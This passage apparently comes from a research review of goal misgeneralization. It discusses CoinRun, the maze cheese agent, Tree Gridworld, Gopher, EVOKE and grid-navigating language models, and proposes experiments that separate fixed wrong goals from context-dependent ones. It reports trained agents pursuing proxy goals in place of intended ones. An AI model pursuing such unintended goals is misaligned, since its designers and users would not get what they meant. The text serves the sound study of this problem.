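| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1 percent |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10 percent |

Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller nonzero shares, so the CoinRun threshold could lie anywhere below 2 percent.

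A short proof in the same work explains why a threshold is possible. Scale the returns so that every level pays between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy does perfectly on the ordinary levels, and at worst gets nothing on the distinguishing ones, so its average return in training satisfies

V(proxy agent) ≥ V(best agent) − α

If α is 0.01, an agent that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.01 in return on average. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce such an agent, though the proof shows only that this is possible.

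The same bound holds for an agent with a wrong mapping. An agent that does perfectly on ordinary levels, but goes to the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels and to the corner in the rest, also loses at most α. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a fixed wrong goal rather than a partly wrong rule, and the averaged curves do not distinguish the two. If the agents at some value of α reach the cheese in half of the test levels, half the networks may always pursue it, or every network may pursue it half the time.

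The threshold also depends on how the agent is trained. Longer training slightly lowered it in Cheese on a Dish. So did using an adversary to find levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible, and training the agent on those levels more often. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method worked at a share of 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version, whose adversary could edit levels and used the exact best possible return, worked at every nonzero share tested in all three environments. A weaker version, which estimated the best return from the agent's own record, did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. A threshold in a training sweep therefore reflects both the data and the method, and it is different from a threshold in the rule that a finished network follows.

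### Sweeps at test time

After training, the same researchers tested one network from each training condition in Cheese in the Corner. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, placed the cheese in each of 122 positions, and recorded the average return for each. Networks trained with more distinguishing levels, or with the more advanced methods, succeeded over a larger part of the maze. Some had blind spots, cheese positions where they performed badly.

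These maps show that partial success can occur within a single network. A blind spot could be a gap in a context-to-goal mapping, but a smooth trade-off between two rewards could also produce one, because neighboring squares can be far apart by path if a wall separates them. A low return also does not show where the mouse went instead. To count a blind spot as a change of goal, an experimenter would have to see the mouse go competently to the corner when the cheese is in the blind spot, and check that it can find cheese there when it has no reason to go to the corner.

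#### Trees that grow back

Tree Gridworld is a better example of a graded sweep, because the researchers measured behavior toward the same object at ten levels of one feature. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid earns 1 for every tree it chops. Trees grow back, but more slowly when few are left. With n trees standing and fewer than ten in all, the chance of a new one is

r = max( r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max) )

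where Shah and colleagues set r_min to one in a million, r_max to 0.3 and n_max to 10. The chance is about 0.26 with seven trees, 0.17 with three and 0.09 with one. With none left it falls to one in a million, so an agent that chops the last tree can expect to wait a very long time. The intended goal is to chop sustainably. The agent learned continuously, without any resets, in 256 copies of the environment.

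At several points during training, the researchers froze the policy and measured its affinity for trees. They placed n trees at random, let every chopped tree reappear at once, and ran the policy for 200 steps. Affinity compares its return with those of two reference policies:

affinity = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

The greedy policy always goes for trees. An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no faster than a random policy, and 1 means it chops as fast as the greedy policy. If the random policy earned 10, the greedy policy 50 and the agent 30, the agent's affinity would be 0.5.

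When the agent had just become good at chopping, it had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. It cleared most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Later, its affinity at one to three trees fell to near zero, and the trees began to recover. By the end, its affinity was near zero for one to six trees and rose sharply from seven upward, and the copies usually held six to nine trees. Shah and colleagues published the curves for one randomly chosen run and reported the same pattern in others.

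The final curve is a step, but it is not evidence of a mapping from tree counts to goals. An agent with the single constant goal of chopping as many trees as possible in the long run would also hold back when trees are scarce and chop when they are plentiful, because the number of trees affects how many it can chop later. In the affinity tests, chopped trees came back at once, so holding back had no benefit. The final agent held back anyway, but a belief carried over from training, where scarcity mattered, explains this well enough.

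The early failure is just as ambiguous. The agent's goal may have been to chop as fast as possible whatever the consequences, or to get the most trees in the long run. In the second case, it would not yet have learned what happens when the last tree is gone, because until then it had been too clumsy to cause a shortage. Comparing the early agent with the later one does not settle which goal it had, because training had changed the network in between. The tests also scattered trees at random, whereas in normal running the agent chops nearby trees first, so the few that remain tend to be far away. As Shah and colleagues point out, the affinity measured at low counts is therefore only a proxy for the agent's behavior in its usual environment.

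A more useful version would measure affinity at each tree count on two kinds of map that differ only in ground color. A long-run goal or a greedy one would give the same curve on both colors. If the step came at seven trees on brown ground and at two on gray, the choice would depend on color as well as tree count.

#### Asking for values that are already known

Shah and colleagues' other test-time sweep used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021. They prompted it with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates a simple expression, such as the sum of two letters and a number, by asking the user for the value of each letter and then giving the answer. These examples stood in for training, and each contained exactly two unknowns. The test expressions contained zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers used 100 randomly generated prompts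 and measured how likely the model was to ask a question or to answer.

With one or three unknown variables, the model generalized correctly, asking for the value of each before answering. With none, it asked a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6. The prompt began with instructions to give the value of the expression once all variables were known.

With n unknowns, the model should ask n questions, but its behavior is closer to asking max(1, n). One constant goal fits the behavior at all four levels, which is to ask at least one question, get the values of any unknowns, and then answer. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal in much the same way. The behavior also fits a context-to-goal mapping in which the model aims to evaluate efficiently when there are letters and to keep the conversation going when there are none. The sweep can't distinguish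 these explanations because the behavior is wrong at only one level.

The sweep makes it unlikely that the model asked a redundant question because it didn't understand that a numeral already has a value. In the sample dialogues with one unknown, such as 6 + u, it asked only about the letter. It also made some arithmetic mistakes, but these aren't evidence about why it asked the question. To look for a mapping, an experimenter could keep the number of unknowns at zero and vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the expression or whether the numbers appear as words. A redundant question in every version would support the constant goal.

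### The maze network that goes to neither place reliably

The network that Mini and colleagues examined came from the middle of Langosco and colleagues' maze sweep. In training, the cheese could be on any free square in the top-right 5 × 5 region. An agent that only went to the corner square would often have missed it, so this network must also have learned to find cheese, at least within that region. The question is what determines whether it leaves the route to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

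Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They excluded mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner never divide, and mazes where the cheese was already in the corner region, which left 5,239. In some mazes the network went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and it often stopped short of the corner square.

The researchers tested eleven measurements of each maze as predictors of whether the network would reach the cheese. Most were distances between two landmarks, measured along the path or in a straight line. The table gives the share of mazes in which each distance alone predicted the outcome correctly. The fork is the square where the two routes divide.

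| Distance used as the only predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3 percent |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | 76.1 percent |
| Fork to cheese, along the path | 75.4 percent |
| Cheese to corner square, along the path | 73.2 percent |
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4 percent |
| Fork to corner square, straight line | 71.2 percent |
| Fork to corner square, along the path | 70.9 percent |

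In all the useful cases, the network was less likely to reach the cheese when the distance was longer. This result alone is also consistent with a constant preference.

In the bottom rows, the distance from the fork to the corner was of no use as a predictor. If the network were weighing a constant reward for cheese against a constant reward for the corner, this distance should matter as much as the distance from the fork to the cheese, because the score model uses only the difference between the two. The result therefore counts against the simplest fixed objective, though not decisively. When most runs end at the cheese, a factor can affect the odds without changing which outcome is more likely, and then it does not improve the predictions. The distances are also correlated, so one effect may mask another. Mini and colleagues dropped these predictors before fitting several together, which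 leaves open whether the distance to the corner matters once the distance to the cheese is held constant. And if the network tends to stop short of the corner square, the distance to that square is the wrong measure of how far it travels.

Correlation is a problem for the other distances as well. With six predictors in one model, accuracy rose to 84.1 percent, but some coefficients changed sign from one random split of the data to the next. Mini and colleagues considered only three of the predictors stable, the three that gave 82.4 percent accuracy. Removing the straight-line distance from cheese to corner cut accuracy to 75.9 percent. Removing either of the others lowered it only slightly, to 81.9 percent without the path distance from fork to cheese and 81.7 percent without the straight-line distance from fork to cheese.

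Much of the argument for a mapping depends on that last predictor, the straight-line distance from fork to cheese, but the evidence for it is thin. A loss of 0.7 percentage points is about 37 mazes in 5,239. Mini and colleagues report that the predictor's sign was stable, but in their tables its coefficient is +0.523 in the model with six predictors and −0.516 in the model with three. They also fitted the three-predictor model to 13 of the networks from the training sweep, for regions of size 3 to 15. The coefficients for path length from fork to cheese and for straight-line distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance from fork to cheese was negative in nine, zero in three, and positive in the network for size 14. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this distance than about path length.

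A direct test of path length compared two mazes with the same straight-line distance to the cheese but a longer path in one. The network was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. Both hypotheses predict this result. Comparing mazes with equal path lengths but different straight-line distances would do more to tell them apart, particularly if the comparison covered several lengths and many mazes.

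The strongest predictor, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, fits two descriptions of the network. The network may have a rule that switches its goal to cheese when the cheese is near the corner where it used to be. Or it may have one fixed reward function that gives more reward for reaching the cheese the closer the cheese is to the corner. These descriptions can make the same predictions for every cheese position, so testing more closely spaced positions would not tell them apart.

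The maze statistics also help interpret Langosco and colleagues' training sweep. The networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 area, while the size 5 network usually did. The improvement across the sweep therefore came at least partly from individual networks going to the cheese in more mazes, not only from more networks acquiring the right goal.

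### When nobody knows which feature to vary

Mini and colleagues had a short list of plausible features to sweep, but in other cases there may be no obvious candidate. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) used a simple environment where an explicit input to the agent could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. They propose that subtle features of the environment act as a hidden goal input. An agent with a missing or incomplete instruction would then treat some detail of the environment as if it supplied the missing information.

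Implicit conditioning is the mapping hypothesis applied to features that nobody has identified. The idea is attractive for goal-conditioned agents, which have to get their goal from the input anyway. But a true goal mixture would also produce inexplicable choices, and Dorn and colleagues present implicit conditioning as an attempted explanation. If researchers can always suppose that a subtler feature is responsible, no failed search for one can count against the idea.

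An experimenter can test whether some feature of the level determines the agent's goal without knowing what that feature is. For the agent that goes for the coin in 60 percent of test levels, the experimenter picks 100 levels and runs each one 50 times from the same starting state, with new random draws for the agent's actions. If the agent chooses at random regardless of context, it should go for the coin in about 60 percent of runs on every level, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If a feature of the level determines the goal, the agent should go for the coin in nearly all runs on about 60 of the levels and in almost none on the rest. Results between these two patterns would suggest that a feature changes the probability of going for the coin but doesn't fully determine it.

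Such a test can rule out a mixture but not a fixed objective, because the levels differ in distance and danger as well as in subtle details. If behavior differs between levels, the experimenter still has to find out which features are responsible and whether those features are neutral.

### Crossing a neutral cue with distance

Most of the ambiguity in these experiments comes from varying a feature that affects cost, or from varying only one feature at a time. A design that varies a neutral cue and a distance together avoids much of it. Imagine a maze agent choosing between a coin and a gem. The experimenter changes the color of the walls from blue to green in three stages and, at each stage, makes the path to the coin longer or shorter than the path to the gem. With blue walls, the coin is worth 2 more than the gem and each extra step costs 0.1. The score model gives these percentages of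 trials in which the agent chooses the coin:

| Explanation and wall color | Coin 10 steps nearer | Equal distance | Coin 10 steps farther | Coin 20 steps farther | Coin 30 steps farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective, any color | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| Mapping, blue | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| Mapping, half green | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 |
| Mapping, green | 50 | 27 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
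| Green walls double the cost of a step | 98 | 88 | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| Green walls make choices noisier | 82 | 73 | 62 | 50 | 38 |

The indifference distance is the number of extra steps at which the agent chooses each goal half the time. Under the fixed objective, it stays at 20 steps for every wall color. Under the mapping, it falls from 20 with blue walls to 10 with half-green walls, and with green walls the agent is indifferent only when the coin is 10 steps nearer than the gem. Each curve slopes gradually under either hypothesis, so we can tell them apart by whether the curve shifts between colors.

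The last two rows show why the experimenter needs to test several distances. Doubling the cost per step moves the indifference distance to 10 steps, as the half-green mapping does, but the percentage at equal distances stays at 88. Extra noise lowers that percentage to 73, the same as under the half-green mapping, but the indifference distance stays at 20 steps.

No choice of distances can distinguish a context-to-goal mapping from a mistaken belief, so the experimenter still has to make sure that, during training, wall color never predicted whether a coin was obtainable.

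The whole design takes only 1,500 episodes, with 100 trials for each combination of three colors and five distances. At that sample size, the difference between 50 and 27 percent is more than three times its standard error. Mini and colleagues ran 10,000 mazes for a single network, but neither they nor the other researchers crossed distance with a neutral cue.

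## Changing one cue and holding the rest fixed

A cue intervention is the smallest version of such a design, needing just two copies of each level that differ only in one cue. Each level serves as its own control, so differences in distance or danger between levels cannot explain the result.

### Building a matched pair

Suppose an agent trained on CoinRun levels with blue backgrounds runs past misplaced coins in test levels with green backgrounds. Background color is then a reasonable cue to change. The experimenter starts the agent midway between a coin on the left and the end wall on the right, and records which it reaches first.

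Before comparing colors, the experimenter checks that color doesn't affect how well the agent reaches either target. In levels where only the coin or only the wall is within reach, the agent should arrive as often and as quickly on green as on blue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids drawn in text, along with altered copies designed to be equally difficult. They reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. They found no significant difference in any measure of performance between the original grids and the altered copies.

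The experimenter then runs the same 200 CoinRun levels in both colors and compares the results level by level. The figures here are invented:

| | Coin first on green | End wall first on green |
|---|---|---|
| Coin first on blue | 10 levels | 120 levels |
| End wall first on blue | 5 levels | 65 levels |

The agent reaches the coin first in 65 percent of the blue levels and 7.5 percent of the green ones. Only the 125 levels where the two runs differ show whether the cue matters. If color had no effect, these would split about evenly between levels where the agent reaches the coin first only on blue and levels where it does so only on green, with a standard deviation of about 6 levels. A goal mixture would also produce an even split. Extra noise on one color could not reverse the majority choice.

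Finally, the experimenter turns the background green again. For a frozen network with no memory between episodes, this only repeats an earlier run. An agent that keeps learning may have changed in the meantime, and returning to green would reveal the change.

Such a result would be strong evidence against a fixed wrong objective, because an agent whose only goal was to reach the right-hand end would run right on levels of both colors. Anyone defending the fixed-objective explanation would have to show that the agent had different beliefs about blue levels.

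Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent's rule may depend on another cue or on several together. Suppose the agent goes for the coin only if the background is blue and the ground is brown. In a test level with a green background and gray ground, it goes to the end wall, and restoring just one of the training colors doesn't change that. But if the experimenter starts with both training colors and changes only one, the agent switches from the coin to the end wall. Testing in both directions helps catch such rules.

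### Which proxy the CoinRun agent learned

Langosco and colleagues made two comparisons of this general kind with their original CoinRun agent. They had trained it with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic guides training but is not used to choose actions afterward.

They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also measured how sensitive the estimate was to each part of the image at the end of a level, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

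The researchers tested the actor in levels where it could walk through the end wall. An actor that sought the states the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, even though the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin was during training.

The agent never stopped in 114 trials, so its true rate of stopping is probably below 3 percent. So if the actor has a fixed proxy goal, that goal is to move right, not to reach the wall. The actor and the critic learned different proxies from the same rewards, which makes the critic's estimates an unreliable guide to what the agent will do.

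Neither comparison shows whether the actor's proxy depends on context. The coin's effect on the critic is an average over many images, which could be near zero even if the coin matters in a minority of levels. It is also weak evidence about the actor, which seemed slightly attracted to misplaced coins in the training sweep. In the wall comparison, touching a coin ends the episode, so if the levels contained coins, any run in which the agent went for one stopped before the wall and could not be among the 114. A permeable wall is also not a neutral cue, because it gives the agent somewhere new to go.

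In a neutral version, the experimenter could paint a picture of an end wall behind a coin in the middle of the level, without blocking the path, and compare four conditions: coin and painted wall, coin alone, painted wall alone, and neither. If the agent has a fixed goal of moving right, it should keep running right in all four. If it stops for the coin only when the painted wall is there, and ignores the painted wall on its own, its pursuit of coins depends on context. Another possible explanation for that result is that the agent only recognizes a coin when there is a wall behind it.

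### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues made a sphere-visiting agent fail by replacing its partner and leaving the spheres, terrain and rewards unchanged. The Cultural General Intelligence Team had built the agent for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Each of its worlds contains at least four spheres, and the agent earns reward by visiting them in a particular circular order, in either direction. Entering the next sphere in the order earns 1, and entering a wrong one loses 1. A random guess at the order has a 1 in 3 chance of being right with four spheres and a 1 in 60 chance with six, so an agent that can copy an expert avoids a lot of searching.

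In training, the partner was a scripted bot that followed the correct order and sometimes left partway through the episode. Shah and colleagues kept a partner present throughout their tests. They tried an "anti-expert", which followed the wrong order, and a bot that moved at random, and the agent followed both. The agent's sensors register every partner as an avatar, so only a partner's movements and the rewards from following it could distinguish a bad partner from a good one.

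The replacement is not entirely neutral, because the agent now has to discover the right order by trial and error, though that order is as easy to walk as before.

Shah and colleagues describe the agent's wrong goal as imitating the demonstration, a fixed objective. Under the mapping hypothesis, the agent may instead take its goal from the partner when there is one and look for the rewarded order when there is none. That rule works as long as the partner is an expert, but fails with an anti-expert.

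The original experiments are evidence against one simple fixed goal, staying close to the partner, because the agent keeps repeating the expert's path after the expert has left. It also copies human players, who move visibly differently from the scripted bots, so its copying does not depend on how the bots move.

The same work includes a matched comparison borrowed from studies of animal imitation. The expert demonstrates one of the two rewarded orders, and the agent consistently follows it, even though the reverse order is equally difficult and gives the same reward. This shows that the agent uses the content of the demonstration and isn't just more active when the expert is present. It does not show that copying is the agent's goal, because an agent that pursued only reward would also stick to an order it had seen an expert use.

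Three further situations would help to separate the explanations that remain:

| Explanation | No partner at any point | Anti-expert leaves partway | Anti-expert replaces an expert after the agent has learned the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal of copying the path it sees | Has nothing to pursue | Keeps repeating the wrong order | Switches to the wrong order |
| Mapping: the partner's order if a partner is present, otherwise the rewarded order | Searches by trial and error | Begins to search | Switches to the wrong order |
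| Wants reward but trusts every partner | Searches by trial and error | Repeats the wrong order until penalties change its belief | Keeps the order it learned, or soon returns to it |
| Wants reward but cannot search alone | Makes little progress | Makes little progress | Keeps the order it learned |

Having the anti-expert leave is the most useful of these for telling a fixed goal from a mapping, but Shah and colleagues kept the partner in place, which excluded this case. Runs with no partner also test the agent's competence. An agent that never learned to search for the order by itself may follow an anti-expert because it has no other way to play.

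### Changing the goal and keeping the situation

If an agent takes its goal as an input, the experimenter can also change the goal and keep the situation fixed. An agent with a fixed objective would act the same way under both goals. So would an agent that ignored the input and inferred its goal from the surroundings.

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small language models that do household chores in a text game. For example, an agent holding a dirty cup should go to the sink if the goal is a clean cup on the table, but straight to the table if any cup will do. They took situations from seven points along a reference solution to each of 134 games that the models had not seen in training, and gave each situation up to three alternative goals. They kept a pair of goals only if both were achievable and not yet achieved, and if the situation, history and available actions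 were identical. In 812 of the pairs, no action advanced both goals.

A pair counted as solved if the action the model ranked highest advanced the current goal in both cases. An agent that ignored the goal would solve none of the pairs, and one that picked actions at random would solve 0.3 percent. A model trained only to imitate successful demonstrations solved 19.5 percent. It got about 55 percent of its individual decisions right, so in roughly seven pairs out of ten it acted correctly under only one of the two goals.

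More than half of its errors were actions that would have been right for the other goal in the pair. Only about one random error in twenty would fit the other goal, because the random success rate of 0.3 percent implies that about one available action in twenty advances a given goal.

One wrong objective shared by all the games would not easily explain these errors, because the goal they fit changes from game to game. A rule that infers the goal from the situation explains them better. Each situation comes from a solution to the game's original task, so the history contains clues to that task. In the demonstrations, those clues always matched the stated goal, so the model may have learned to rely on them. Guo and colleagues call such errors habitual, and a habit of taking certain actions in certain contexts need not involve pursuing a goal. A single choice cannot distinguish such a habit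 from pursuit of an inferred goal, but letting the model continue for several steps could show whether it goes on to complete the original task.

Guo and colleagues then compared three ways of continuing the training. EVOKE, their own method, puts several goals to the model in the same situation and trains it to rank the available actions differently under each. One comparison model practiced ranking with the original goals only. Another had the same alternative goals as EVOKE but learned by imitating the good actions. The figures below are rounded, and several of them follow from the differences that Guo and colleagues report:

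| Training | Goal pairs solved | Decisions that fit the other goal | New games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 20 percent | 23 percent | 60 percent |
| Then ranking, original goals only | 24 percent | 13 percent | 86 percent |
| Then imitation, with alternative goals | 44 percent | 11 percent | 84 percent |
| Then EVOKE | 47 percent | 6 percent | 92 percent |

Ranking with the original goals raised the completion rate from 60 to 86 percent, but the share of correct decisions in the goal pairs stayed at about 55 percent. That model played better mainly because it made fewer invalid moves. Completion rates in ordinary games are therefore weak evidence of whether a model is responding to its stated goal. Even after EVOKE, the model failed on more than half of the pairs.

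### A decoy that used to agree with the goal

Whereas the clues in Guo and colleagues' games arose by themselves, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*. They trained a simulated drone to land on a target by copying an expert's actions (behavior cloning). The drone's input included the true target and a decoy, and their horizontal coordinates had a correlation of 0.9 in training. At test time, Christie and colleagues removed the correlation but left the true target in the input.

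One kind of policy network then landed successfully in 77.0 percent of trials and another in 59.4 percent. Adding a training penalty that encourages a network to ignore the same inputs in similar situations raised these rates to 88.4 and 76.6 percent. This suggests that the policies trained without the penalty had relied partly on inputs they should have ignored. But Christie and colleagues report only how often landings succeeded, so a failed trial could have ended at the decoy, somewhere between the decoy and the target, or in a crash.

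A compromise between the targets would look different from a switch of goals. Suppose the drone aims 30 percent of the way from the true target to the decoy. A landing counts as successful only within 5 centimeters of the target, so this drone fails whenever the decoy is more than about 17 centimeters from the target. Its success rate would depend on the decoy's position, even though the drone applies the same rule in every trial.

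An experimenter could tell the two apart with matched pairs of trials, moving the decoy by 10 centimeters, changing nothing else, and measuring how far the landing point shifts. If the drone always compromises in this way, the landing point shifts by 3 centimeters in every pair. If it follows the decoy in some contexts and the target in others, the landing point shifts by 10 centimeters in some pairs and not at all in the rest. Christie and colleagues use a similar measure for a real robot arm, recording how far its commanded position moves when they displace an object by one centimeter.

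They also planted clues in a simpler task that does require a context-to-goal mapping. A point moves through a space with two goals, and the sign of one input determines which goal it should approach. In training, some irrelevant inputs were correlated with the correct goal. When that correlation was removed, the plain policies ended an average of 7.0 and 5.2 units from the goal, in a space where each coordinate runs from −10 to 10. The penalty roughly halved both distances. A version of the penalty that made the network ignore the same inputs in every situation did worse than no penalty. Each goal's position matters only when the sign input selects that goal, so a penalty that treats relevance as constant interferes with the mapping the policy needs.

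The average distance does not show whether the point went to the wrong goal or stopped between the two. Two matched pairs would help. Flipping only the switch should send the point to the other goal, and changing only the irrelevant inputs should not change where it goes.

### Separating a mistaken belief from a wrong goal

In any of these tests, a cue may change behavior by changing what the agent believes. If the agent pursues the intended goal once the experimenter supplies the information it seems to lack, a mistaken belief probably caused the earlier behavior.

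GPT-OSS-20B received the whole grid at every step but could still represent it inaccurately. To look for such errors, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activations. The probe was right for about 70 percent of squares, and on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. Arghal and colleagues treated its output as the model's own map of the grid.

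Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were not optimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. An agent that steps away from the goal may therefore be heading for the goal's location on its decoded map. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate maps.

However, the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four directions in an open grid are often equally good, so even a map with the goal in a random place could make a given move look right about half the time. The match was also poorest where the model erred most. The decoded map accounted for 88 percent of the wrong moves in nearly open grids, where only one move in eighteen was wrong, but for 37 percent in mazes, where a third were wrong. Counting all moves, the true grid predicted the model's actions better than the decoded map did. Allowing several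 possible positions for the agent and the goal reversed this, but it also gave every move more chances to count as correct.

These comparisons are correlational. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations directly, the model's choice of action changed only if they intervened in all layers at once. In a simpler test, the experimenter could supply the missing information by printing the coordinates of the agent and the goal beside the grid, then rerun the trials in which the model took a detour. If the detours disappear and the decoded map becomes more accurate, the model had the right goal and a poor map. If the map improves but the detours remain, the cause is more likely to be poor planning or a different goal.

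Guo and colleagues used probes to study another kind of belief, about what an action will do. From a language model's activations just before an action, they could predict whether an object would end up held, hot, clean, cool or in a particular container. The predictions were more than 97 percent accurate even when the same action led to different results in different situations, and even before the model had any training on the household games. The model trained on demonstrations encoded the consequences equally well but solved only a fifth of the goal pairs. Its errors are therefore unlikely to come from missing information about what its actions would do, although a probe can find information that the model does not use when it selects an action.

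Arghal and colleagues also found detours that look more like the pursuit of another goal. They placed a key in grids that had no door, where it was useless. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key. The model collected the key in 67 percent of runs. Each of these grids had a twin without the key. Checking how often the model took the same path in the twin would isolate the key's effect, but Arghal and colleagues report only the average overlap between the paths in the two versions, about 66 percent. Two runs through the same grid would also differ somewhat, because the model's choices are partly random.

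They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The association could work as a goal, with the model valuing keys for their own sake, or as a belief that a key will be needed later. The prompt explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant, but stating explicitly that this grid has no door and that the key does nothing would be a stronger test. The experimenter would need a control prompt with an irrelevant statement of the same length, because any extra sentence could change the model's behavior. If only the statement about the key stops the detours, the model probably believed that the key was useful. If the detours continue, the experimenter should ask the model whether the key has any use before concluding that it wants the key anyway.

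## Making two candidate goals compete

GPT-OSS-20B could pick up a useless key and still reach its goal a few steps later, so its detours do not show whether it would give up the key or the goal. In a forced conflict, the experimenter puts two candidate goals in the same level and records which one the agent reaches first. The experimenter then changes neutral features of the level and checks whether the agent still reaches the same goal first.

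In the best-known test of this kind, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location gave no clue to the goal. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each sharing one feature with the training goal. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues mention no matching exclusion for runs in which the gem lay on the way to the line, and those would have counted as choices of the gem.

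The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the agent clearly went to the gem more often in these mazes. Whether it made a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward did not distinguish between color and shape. Langosco and colleagues count the result as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

### When the conflict is itself a cue

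In training, the agent had never seen a gem, a red line, or two objects in one maze. An agent whose goal depends on context could treat any of these as a cue to switch goals. For example, it might go to the line when there is one object and to whatever is yellow when there are two. It would then choose the yellow gem in every conflict, even though it pursues lines everywhere else.

The main weakness of forced conflicts is that creating one may change the goal the experimenter wants to measure, because training never included the conflict. Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment act as a hidden goal input. Their proposal makes this problem more plausible, since a second object is a much bigger change than a subtle feature.

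Repeating the same conflict under many neutral cues answers much of this objection. Suppose the experimenter builds 20 versions of the gem-and-line test that differ only in wall color, floor pattern or left-right orientation, and runs each version 100 times. If the agent's true rate of choosing the gem is 80 percent in every version, chance will typically move the observed rates by about 4 points. A rate of only 40 percent in one version would be far outside that range. The conflict is equally novel in all 20 versions, so novelty can't explain such a reversal. The reversal would be evidence for a mapping, provided the agent can see and reach both objects equally well in each version.

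If the gem wins in all 20 versions, the ranking is stable across those cues, but a rule triggered by the sight of two objects would give the same result. To help separate these explanations, the experimenter can put the gem alone in some mazes and the red line alone in others, and count how often the agent reaches the object before time runs out. If it reaches the line in 90 percent of these trials and the gem in 40 percent, but chooses the gem when both are present, the conflict has probably changed its choice. If the gem comes out ahead in both kinds of trial, the two-object rule becomes a much less plausible explanation. If the agent always reaches whichever object is present, the single-object trials give no ranking and the question stays open.

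### What the agents could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the experiment with the gem and the line. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found that the agent often couldn't see the objects in the original mazes, because the program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

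An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see, and pick at random if it sees both or neither. With these rates, it would reach the gem first in about 65 percent of mazes. The original agent did so in 89 percent, so visibility alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the agent could have seen a conflict in only about half the mazes, which is why Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original evidence relatively weak.

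They then built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colors, in which reaching either object ended the episode. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so episode length served as a check on competence.

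An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated 80 percent as a full preference. Some agents trained on a red line chose it more than 80 percent of the time when the alternative was a blue or green line. The researchers suggest that these agents may have mistaken the other line for a wall, rather than having a stronger desire for red.

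Most of the agents trained on the yellow line stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original test. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. To a person, both tests set color against shape in the same way. But the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow consists of red and green together. A network can learn to find a yellow line through either of these two channels. On a black background, its choice of channel determines which objects it can see:

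| Channel the agent relies on | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel sees the yellow gem but not the red line, so it faces no conflict between them. It goes to the gem even if it would choose a line whenever it could see one.

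Several results support this account. The original background textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could make one channel more useful than another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the new agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. The more strongly an agent preferred the green line to the red one, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

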